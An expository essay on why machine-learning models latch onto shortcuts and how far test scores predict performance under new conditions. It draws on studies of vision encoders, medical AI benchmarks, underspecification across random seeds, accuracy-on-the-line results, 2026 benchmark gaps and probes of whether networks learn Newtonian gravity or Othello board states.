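Someone looking through the photographs of cows might notice all the grass, but other shortcuts rely on details that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. These numbers often contain information about the camera and the file's compression. The paper traced this to the training data, where settings tend to vary with the subject. Among 40 million captioned web images, for example, photographs of football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

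To find out whether such links cause the sensitivity, they created some of their own. They defined 22 settings for JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image's pixels, and assigned one to each class of object in a large photograph collection. They then trained networks on versions of the collection in which varying proportions of the images were compressed with their class's setting. As the link grew stronger, the networks got worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs but better on test photographs that had the same link as the training data. A developer who used only a held-out test would therefore have seen steady improvement as the model became less useful.

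The networks also became more sensitive to traces that Stojnić and colleagues hadn't manipulated, such as those left by resizing or by the make of camera. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the link between subjects and camera settings across three sets of 6.4 million web images, and again found that a stronger link made recognition depend more on the camera. The effect was mild with the links that occur naturally in the photograph collection, and most of what those networks learned was about the objects.

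Randomly blurring the training images, changing their colours and turning some of them grey greatly reduced the sensitivity and raised one network's accuracy on sketches of the same objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. So a fourth hospital with different scanners has reason to worry even if its X-rays look the same as those from the other hospitals.

### Checking whether a model uses a pattern

A model may not use a feature even if that feature predicts the label in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) removes such features from the input to test whether a model uses them. It studies classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard training dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A language model proposed patterns like this and wrote each one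 as a short piece of code, so the researchers could check it against every example. For the patterns that did predict a label, another language model edited sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. If the classifier then gave the associated label a lower probability, it had been using the pattern.

Of ten patterns that predicted a label, the classifier BERT used nine. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, used six. Neither model used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. Someone who studied only the training data would have picked that pairing as a likely shortcut.

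Ravuru and Srivastava also tested thirteen patterns in two collections of film reviews and found, as they had expected, that the classifier depended on none of them. Words of praise predict a positive review because they are part of what makes it positive, so removing one while keeping the review positive shouldn't change the classification. In the pairs of sentences, by contrast, "never" can appear whether or not there is a contradiction.

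In a check of 100 of these edits, 94 left the right answer unchanged. When several patterns occurred together, the edits removed them all at once, so the measured effects may overstate each pattern's contribution. The method also can't find shortcuts that nobody can write as a simple test on the text, such as differences in style.

### Frontier models on medical questions

BERT and RoBERTa, from 2018 and 2019, are tiny by current standards. Larger models have learned far more, but they can still reach the right answer in an unintended way. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes tests of six models, including GPT-5, on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case history with a medical image. GPT-5 correctly answered 80.9% of the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the images and 67.6% without them. Removing the images made relatively little difference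 to the models' scores on questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*.

GPT-5's correct answers without the image mean that the 80.9% doesn't measure how well it reads medical images. These answers aren't necessarily mistakes in reasoning, since a good doctor can often guess the disease from the history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for other ways to reach the right answer in six collections of medical image questions, including hints in the wording of the answers, writing visible in the image and traces of the device that took it. They removed parts of the questions, and also repaired some questions without changing the medical point or the right answer. They stress that models may still use the images, but conclude that a claim about reasoning from images needs evidence about how the model reached its answers.

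The most informative cases are those in which the cues conflict, as in a photo of a cow on sand. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real patient cases to seven frontier systems, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed all 224 grades. When a misleading history conflicted with an image that showed the truth, the systems tended to follow the history, and they gave their wrong answers fluently, with no sign of doubt. We can't estimate from 32 unusual cases how often the systems fail with ordinary patients. Relying on the history may even work well on average, as relying on the background does for telling cows from camels, but patients with misleading histories most need somebody to look at the scan.

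### How well remedies work

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can often reduce a model's reliance on it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network after training. On the tissue images, average accuracy across the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis rose from 55.3% to between 63.2% and 81.3%, depending on the method.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation came first in six of nine comparisons, more often than any other method. It alters copies of the images just enough to reverse the network's answer, then asks an expert whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the copy to the training set with its original label. These results may overstate how well the method works, because Bender helped to invent it and the "expert" in these experiments was a network trained on data without the shortcut. On a second version of the tissue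 data, the method made no difference.

Finding an unknown shortcut is harder. Delzer and Bender tried an existing technique that groups images by which parts most influenced the network. It gave usable results for only five of the nine datasets, even though they already knew what they were looking for and tuned it extensively. On the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared only on some of the healthy samples and missed the difference in tint. Choosing between corrected models was also unreliable because most of the validation sets contained only two images of each rare combination.

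Removing one shortcut can make a model worse on some inputs. Suppose 80% of the cow photographs carry an agency's watermark and 80% of the camel photographs don't. By Alavi's rule, the watermark counts ln 4, or 1.39. For a cow on sand with a watermark and a clear outline, the evidence for "cow" is

2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.65

so the model gets it right. If the developer trains the model to ignore watermarks, the sum becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the model calls the cow a camel. The watermark had been making up for the misleading background. Training the model to ignore the background instead would be enough by itself, because the shape outweighs the watermark.

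Alavi found the same effect in photographs of birds with added backgrounds and watermarks. Training a network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Its accuracy on the worst combination of cues still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and reached 98.2% when it was trained to ignore both the background and the watermark. These results used exact edits, made with a record of which pixels belonged to the background. On a set of car photographs with two shortcuts, exact edits raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1%, but edits by an image generator raised it only to 72.0%. On photographs of people with blond hair, the generated edits didn't help.

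Li, Kumar and Pathak take a different approach that doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x). A generative classifier learns how probable each image is given the label, P(x | y), and Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each label. To do this well, it has to learn what whole images of cows look like, so it can't stop at the grass. The push from examples that fit the shortcut therefore doesn't fade. They compared the two kinds on five standard benchmarks, training every model from scratch:

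| Benchmark | Hard cases | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | Worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images | New hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | Worst group | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five, but on toxic comments, accuracy on ordinary held-out examples fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. On hair colour, simply balancing the classes did almost as well, at 68.9%. Classifying an image with a generative classifier also took far too much computing to be practical. Training from scratch may explain part of the large gap on birds, because in Alavi's experiments an ordinary network already trained on a large photograph collection reached 74.1% on a similar test.

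Generative classifiers avoid some shortcuts because they give more weight to features that match the label consistently. This helps when the intended feature is the more consistent one. When Li, Kumar and Pathak made the intended feature much noisier in a simulation, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one, both on familiar data and under new conditions.

Every method needs some assumption of this kind because, as with green and grue, we can't tell from the training data alone which feature will stay reliable. We have to know something about animals to know that shape is a better guide than background.

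### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. In the best-known case, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Others made a network read a stop sign as a yield sign by putting stickers on it. At first, many researchers thought that the network had memorised random quirks of its training images and that attackers were exploiting them.

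Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explains why this account is at best incomplete. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that a network classified it as a cat, then added it to the training set with the label "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but the resulting networks did well on normal photographs. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that actually distinguish cats from dogs. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, networks became more resistant to adversarial changes but less accurate on normal photographs.

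Some features that no person would use to make predictions about new cases may therefore still support reliable ones. Buckner compares them to colours that many birds can see and most people can't. A patch of plumage may look dull to us and still determine which bird finds a mate. He speculates that the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well because it uses features of this kind, spread along the whole length of the molecule. If he is right, a scientist who used only features people can recognise would discard real information.

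Buckner distinguishes artefacts from both signal and noise. Artefacts are useful for prediction but come from the way we gather or process the data, so he doesn't conclude that we should trust every feature that predicts well. While cycling in Germany, he found that sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine, which happened nowhere else in the country. The jagged lines in his vision were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they weren't a feature of it. What counts as an artefact also depends on what we want. Lens flare usually spoils a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with it on purpose.

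He suggests several ways to tell artefacts from real features. One is to find out which choices in a network's design produce which features. Another is to train many different kinds of network and see whether the same feature appears in all of them. This should catch artefacts of a particular network, but not a shortcut in the data. Networks of any design could learn the tint of a hospital's slides if they all trained on those slides, so the comparison also needs data from different sources.

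Buckner also proposes using intervention to test whether a feature is an artefact. Treating his migraine would change nothing in the forest, which suggests that the jagged lines he saw were an artefact. This test is too strict for diagnosis, and Buckner himself allows that some sciences may need a weaker one. Erasing a cloudy patch from an X-ray would not cure the patient, but the patch is still a proper sign of pneumonia. A more useful test is whether the feature changes when the disease does. When a patient recovers, the patch clears at any hospital. A scanner's mark on the film is linked to the disease only as long as the hospital keeps sending its sickest patients to that scanner.

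### Does trust depend on the user's purposes?

If Buckner is right, calling a feature a shortcut can reflect our interests rather than an error in the model. For example, Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression and camera traces were worse at recognising objects but better at telling real photographs from computer-generated ones. Someone who checks images for forgery wants a network that responds to those traces.

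One possible reply is that trust was always relative to a purpose, so nothing has changed. A picture agency that wants to sort more photographs from the same source should prefer the background model, which will be right 95% of the time, to the shape model, which will be right 90% of the time. More generally, the background model is the better choice for any user if the background matches the label in more than 90% of the photographs they care about, and for that user the background isn't a shortcut.

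This reply is correct but incomplete. The user's purpose determines which photographs matter and which mistakes are serious, but *q* is a fact about those photographs, and wanting it to be high doesn't make it high. A hospital that uses a classifier only on its own tissue slides has a clear and modest purpose. If the classifier responds to tint, it may fail as soon as the laboratory buys a different stain, and staff who don't know it relies on tint have no reason to run a new test first. They would be using the classifier for the same purpose as before, with much less reason to trust it.

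The purposes of people other than the user may also matter. Delzer and Bender's network was right about 99% of held-out tissue images, which might satisfy the managers of the two hospitals. But it was wrong about most of the cancers from the hospital where cancer was rare. Like the managers, a patient there wants a correct diagnosis, but she has no good reason to trust the network if her tissue is cancerous, and she can't know beforehand whether it is.

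## How far test scores predict performance under new conditions

Two networks can rely on different features and still get the same score on a held-out test, so their scores on other tests may differ. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much by training the same networks repeatedly and changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

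### Identical training, different results

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. On average, the copies labelled 75.9% of held-out photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs predicted its score on the pixelated ones weakly or not at all.

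In one experiment, ten copies of a network were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a kind of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random weights at the start of the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and scores vary more on small samples. But a statistical test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007, so sample size is unlikely to explain the difference.

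D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can yield many models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere. This differs from the problem of a model recognising cows by the grass around them. If a shortcut like that is the best predictor in the training data, every model trained on the data should learn it and fail in the same way. In an underspecified case, several rules fit the training data equally well, and chance determines which one a model learns.

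They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic that depends on two numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Suppose they are growing by about 10% a day. That fits β = 0.2 with D = 10, and it fits β = 0.6 with D = 2 just as well. The share of the population infected at the peak is

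1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

The forecast is 15% if people stay infectious for ten days and 1.5% if they stay infectious for two. More early case counts would hardly help to show which forecast is right, but a doctor could tell by finding out how long patients stay infectious.

In the ImageNet results, all 50 copies did very badly on pixelated photographs, and their shared fall of 56 points was much larger than the differences between them. On a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings, the copies had similar average scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but they often disagreed about particular images. Two copies typically gave different labels to 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

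### Seeds and language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender matched US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others with nearly the same score.

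Later studies of language models had more mixed results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small models, ten at each of five sizes, and found that accuracy was mostly consistent across random seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that copies trained with different seeds gave to the next word. Copies of larger models diverged and then became more alike again late in training, but copies of smaller models never became more alike again. Copies also agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. These results suggest that scale reduces the problem and that chance matters most where training examples are scarce.

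Neither of these results is about behaviour under new conditions. Similar accuracy also doesn't imply similar answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two copies of a language model that both score 60% but give the same answer to only 20% of the questions. The copies never fail on the same question, and their overlap is the lowest possible, because two models that are each right on 60% of the questions must both be right on at least 20% of them.

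A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to other models trained by the same procedure. If the company retrains its X-ray classifier and the new version also scores 95%, a hospital that had checked the old version on images from its own scanners should check the new one too.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that held-out scores often predict scores under new conditions very well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as logistic regression to large neural networks. For each pair of old and new conditions, they plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source (horizontal axis) against its accuracy on data from the new source (vertical axis). In many of these plots, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line.

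The plot's axes use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% is longer than one from 50% to 51%. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training source | New conditions | Models | R² |
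|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small images | A new set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

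The models often lost a good deal of accuracy under new conditions, but the straight line makes the size of the loss predictable. Suppose earlier X-ray classifiers all dropped by 0.5 on the probit scale when they moved to the fourth hospital. A score of 90% on the held-out test would then become about 78% there, 95% would become about 87%, and 98% would become about 94%. The hospital could use this to forecast how a new classifier would do, but only after someone had measured several others on the hospital's X-rays. A line from a different hospital might have a different slope or height.

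Miller and colleagues found that changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the settings of the training algorithm moved a model along the line but not off it. In Woodward's terms, the relationship is invariant under these interventions. It is still a shallow regularity, because they offer only a candidate theory of when it should hold, based on a simplified model of the data.

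The relationship was weak in some cases, including one that closely resembles the hospital's. Among models that looked for tumours in tissue slides, those with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. The relationship was also weak for images with certain kinds of artificial noise.

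The findings about seeds and about the line conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different held-out scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost equal scores, which could hardly be used to predict differences under new conditions. The kind of change also matters. Scores carried over well to new photographs collected in much the same way, but badly to corrupted images and to slides stained by another laboratory.

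A related method estimates accuracy under new conditions without needing correct labels for them. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree usually does too, and agreement can be measured on unlabelled images. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this method works well unless the data contain a misleading correlation, in which case agreement is higher than accuracy would suggest. This makes sense because two networks that both rely on the background will give a cow on sand the same wrong label.

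### When better scores go with worse performance

The line can even slope downwards, so that models with better held-out scores do worse under new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that this can happen when some training labels are wrong, the model learns to reproduce all of those errors, and the data contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer.

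Suppose someone mislabels a healthy patient's X-ray as "COVID-19". Nothing in the lungs supports that label, so the network can only reproduce it by using something else in the image, such as the exact brightness of one corner. Each memorised mistake can make the network rely slightly more on such details. This may do little harm on held-out images from the same source, but a new scanner may change many of these details at once.

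In a linear model, the sum is simple. If a shift changes each nuisance feature *i* by δᵢ, and the model gives that feature a weight wᵢ, the model's score for an image changes by

Σ wᵢδᵢ

If a model gives 1,000 nuisance features a weight of 0.01 each, and a new scanner shifts every one of them by 0.5 in the unfavourable direction, the score falls by 5, even though each feature contributes only 0.005. This reverses the label of any image that was on the correct side of the boundary by less than 5. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the shifts are partly random.

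A larger training set can give a model more wrong labels to memorise. If 1% of labels are wrong, 10,000 images include 100 mistakes and a million include 10,000. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it under new conditions.

They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was linked to the kind of object shown. With clean labels, networks that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. When label noise was introduced with a probability of one half, and networks had memorised every training label, those that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. When training stopped before full memorisation, the relationship was positive again, but weaker than with clean labels. The reversal therefore depended on both the noise and the memorising, and this much noise is an extreme case.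 But medical developers can't assume that their labels are clean, and they can't tell from a held-out score alone how much a network has memorised.

### What an average can hide

A positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data can also hide a large group of cases for which the correlation is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to say whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then searched the new collection for images on which the models that were more accurate on the familiar collections did worse, and found a group of 55,000, or 77% of the collection,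 for which the correlation was −0.60.

It may seem impossible for the trend to be positive overall and negative on three-quarters of the images. Take 1,000 new images, of which 770 belong to the selected group, and two models, A and B, with B better on the familiar data:

| | Selected group (770) | Other images (230) | All images (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 620 correct | 100 correct | 720 correct |
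| Model B | 600 correct | 200 correct | 800 correct |

B has the better average because its large advantage on the other images outweighs its small disadvantage on the selected group. A hospital that chose B for that average would get worse results for most of its patients.

The researchers selected this group of images to get a negative correlation, so the selection itself could explain the result. To check, they chose the images using some models and measured the correlation on others. The correlation was weaker but still negative when the two sets of models had different architectures. It stayed strongly positive for randomly chosen images and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so the group doesn't simply consist of hard cases. Such groups varied in size, and in one collection of drawings the largest clearly negative group made up only 6% of the images.

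These checks show that the pattern holds for new models, but not whether it holds for new patients. The group is a list of particular images, and a doctor would need a description to tell whether a new image belongs in it. Salaudeen and colleagues found that certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the group (68%) than in the whole collection (61%), but this difference is far too small to identify who is at risk. They also asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common in collections of ordinary photographs, and got inconsistent results.

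The lines may also rise because the benchmarks are too easy for models that use shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading test sets for new conditions don't change the misleading correlations enough to expose a model that relies on them. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, a model that uses the background will still do well. A rising line is therefore encouraging for someone whose conditions resemble the benchmark's, but it doesn't show that the models have avoided shortcuts.

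### A bound that nobody can fully measure

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a model can do under new conditions. Let R_old(f) be the model's error rate under the old conditions and R_new(f) its error rate under the new ones. Then

R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + d + λ

The term *d* measures the distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of the type in question, between how often the two models disagree under the old conditions and how often they disagree under the new ones. The term λ, the best joint error, is the lowest value of R_old(g) + R_new(g) that any single model *g* of this type could achieve.

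To prove the bound, let *g* be that best joint model. Whenever *f* is wrong under the new conditions, either *g* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the new error of *f* is at most the new error of *g* plus the models' rate of disagreement under the new conditions. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most *d* higher than under the old conditions. Under the old conditions, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their old errors. Adding these gives the bound.

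A tester can estimate R_old(f) from a held-out test, within the usual sampling error. Estimating *d* requires images from the new conditions, though not their correct labels, so the tester can't do it before those images exist. λ will be large if no single rule works well in both places, for example because the new hospital defines a case differently. Estimating λ requires correct labels for the new images too, and anyone with enough labelled images to do that could measure the model's error on them directly.

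Even *d* alone can make the bound useless. The networks in the 2018 study of pneumonia could tell X-rays from two sources apart almost perfectly. A network that always answers "no" and one that answers "yes" only to images from the new hospital would almost never disagree about the old images and almost always disagree about the new ones, so *d* is close to 1. The upper limit on the classifier's new error is then about 100%. For a less flexible type of model, *d* might be 0.1 and λ 0.04, and a classifier with an old error of 5% would have a new error of at most 19%. But the hospital could rely on that figure only if it had an independent reason to believe the value of λ.

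### Benchmarks and real work in 2026

For current language models, the change from testing to use often involves much more than a new source of images. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They point out that benchmarks usually contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Real tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools.

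Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were about level at the top of that index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, which Epoch's staff graded by hand, and that Fable averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In the October round, the previous versions of Astra and Fable had both averaged 65%. An employer who had only the index could not have known that Fable was now better than Astra at this kind of work.

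The comparison is suggestive but small. The October round had eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a 17-point difference in the average could come from very large differences on just two of them. Part of the gap may also be due to averaging within the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

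The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how a system will perform in real use. Tests can understate performance as well as overstate it, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, a result Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

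The two setups differ mainly in memory. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the adapted setup preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At its best reasoning effort for each setup, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one and 99.9% with the adapted one. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and 98.4%. The same two changes had already tripled an older model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With these settings, the older model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public scoreboard had got past the first.

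Each score describes a model together with the software around it, so neither is the true one, and the more relevant score for a customer is the one whose software is more like their own. Someone who saw only the standard score would underestimate what Astra could do in a product that preserves its reasoning, which matters if the worry is about dangerous abilities. Comparing the two scores also helps explain the failures. Because the games and the model stayed the same, the change of setup must account for most of the difference, which means many of the failures came from lost reasoning rather than from games that were too hard for the model.

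### Does broader training bring new conditions inside the range?

Much of this evidence can be read more optimistically. Conditions are new only relative to a model's training data, and current models train on far more data than the 2020 networks did. Pixelated photographs or slides from another hospital may no longer be new to them. If so, failures under new conditions were largely a result of narrow training, and broader training will continue to reduce them.

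Some results support this. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network first trained on a much bigger photograph collection. It labelled 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and its copies differed less. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested general models that had learned from images and text together. These models' test scores correlated strongly with their performance on the X-rays (at least 0.94), whereas ordinary models with higher test scores had done worse on the same X-rays.

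Broader training didn't remove the differences between copies. On photographs with very low contrast, the larger network's accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 9.1% for ResNet-50, but it also varied more between copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points rather than 0.8. The researchers warn against treating their result for the general models as evidence of robustness. Those models weren't deliberately trained on either the familiar or the new collections, so both may have been equally new to them. But many of the images are public, so the models may instead have trained on both collections, including the test images. In that case, their scores would be weak evidence of how accurately they would read future patients' X-rays.

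The optimistic reading is probably right about many familiar kinds of change, such as blur or an unusual camera angle, but it helps a tester less with any particular case. Developers seldom publish everything that a model trained on, so an outsider often can't tell whether the training data now covers a given condition. A condition may also be covered but rare, like the uncommon words on which Fehlauer and colleagues' models agreed less. Success also doesn't always require familiar material. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra writing out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played, which suggests that it can adapt to some new conditions during use. An X-ray classifier can't adapt in this way if its weights are fixed and it processes one image at a time with no feedback on its answers.

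The training data of a classifier released today can't include images from a scanner that goes on sale next year, although those images may be similar enough to older ones that the classifier works just as well on them. The fourth hospital can check by testing the classifier on a random sample of its own X-rays. With 300 images and an error rate near 5%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a fall in accuracy to 87% but not to 94%.

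## Whether accurate behaviour shows that the underlying rule was learned

If the X-ray classifier did well at several new hospitals in a row, staff might conclude that it had learned what COVID-19 looks like and would do well almost anywhere. That conclusion is hard to check, because nobody can write down the correct rule for recognising COVID-19 in an X-ray. Checking whether a system has learned the rule for how planets move is easier, because Newton published that rule in 1687.

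Early in that century, Johannes Kepler had worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they didn't explain why planets move this way, and they couldn't be used for other problems, such as the tides. Newton derived Kepler's laws from a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

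### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. On new solar systems from the same simulation, its R² was above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1% of the typical spread in the positions. Its predictions were also clearly more accurate than assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

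Next, they fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples of a new task. The task was to give the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law this is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the network received the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems. To find the law that its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five separate samples of solar systems gave five different laws:

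| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. Under the law for sample 2, the force varies by less than a factor of two, whereas under Newton's law doubling the distance divides the force by four. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor and repeated the search, they recovered Newton's law in every sample.

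That predictor had an advantage, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so no network could work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the force at two moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The search then returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance but is still the wrong law.

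The five formulas probably shouldn't be read as five laws stored in the network, because a search of this kind returns some formula for any set of numbers. If the predictions are poor, the formula will tend to fit the quirks of each sample. It is safer to conclude that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law or any other simple law that held across the samples.

The network's accurate forecasts are still excellent grounds for trusting it to predict the positions of planets in more solar systems from the same simulation. But they could not show that it had learned Newton's law and not just Kepler's laws. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse and both theories give the same positions.

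### Testing how a network learns

Fine-tuning on forces is one example of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A learner must favour some rules over others to do better than chance on new inputs, so the probe tests which rules a network favours by examining how it extends a few examples of a new task. A network that has learned that planets have masses, positions and velocities should extend the examples in ways that depend on those quantities.

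The method is easiest to follow with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. The researchers trained networks on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, to predict the next move. The same moves in a different order can lead to the same board. To find out whether a network treats such lists alike, the researchers assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples and recorded its answers for other lists of moves. They did this 100 times with new random assignments, and measured two things:

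- how often the network gives the same answer to two lists that lead to the same board (respecting state)
- how often it gives different answers to two lists that lead to different boards (distinguishing state).

Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would treat identical states alike but never tell different states apart. Vafa and colleagues scaled each measure so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

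The networks' top-ranked next move was legal about 90% of the time or more, yet they did poorly on the probe. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An identical transformer that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello hadn't helped the first one learn new tasks about the board. Training did make other kinds of network better at respecting state, but it made them worse at distinguishing it too.

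A further experiment suggests that the networks instead tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. Treating such boards alike is sensible for a network that only has to predict moves, but it matters when someone uses the network for something else, such as working out which player has more discs. The networks that did better on the probe also did better on tasks of this kind.

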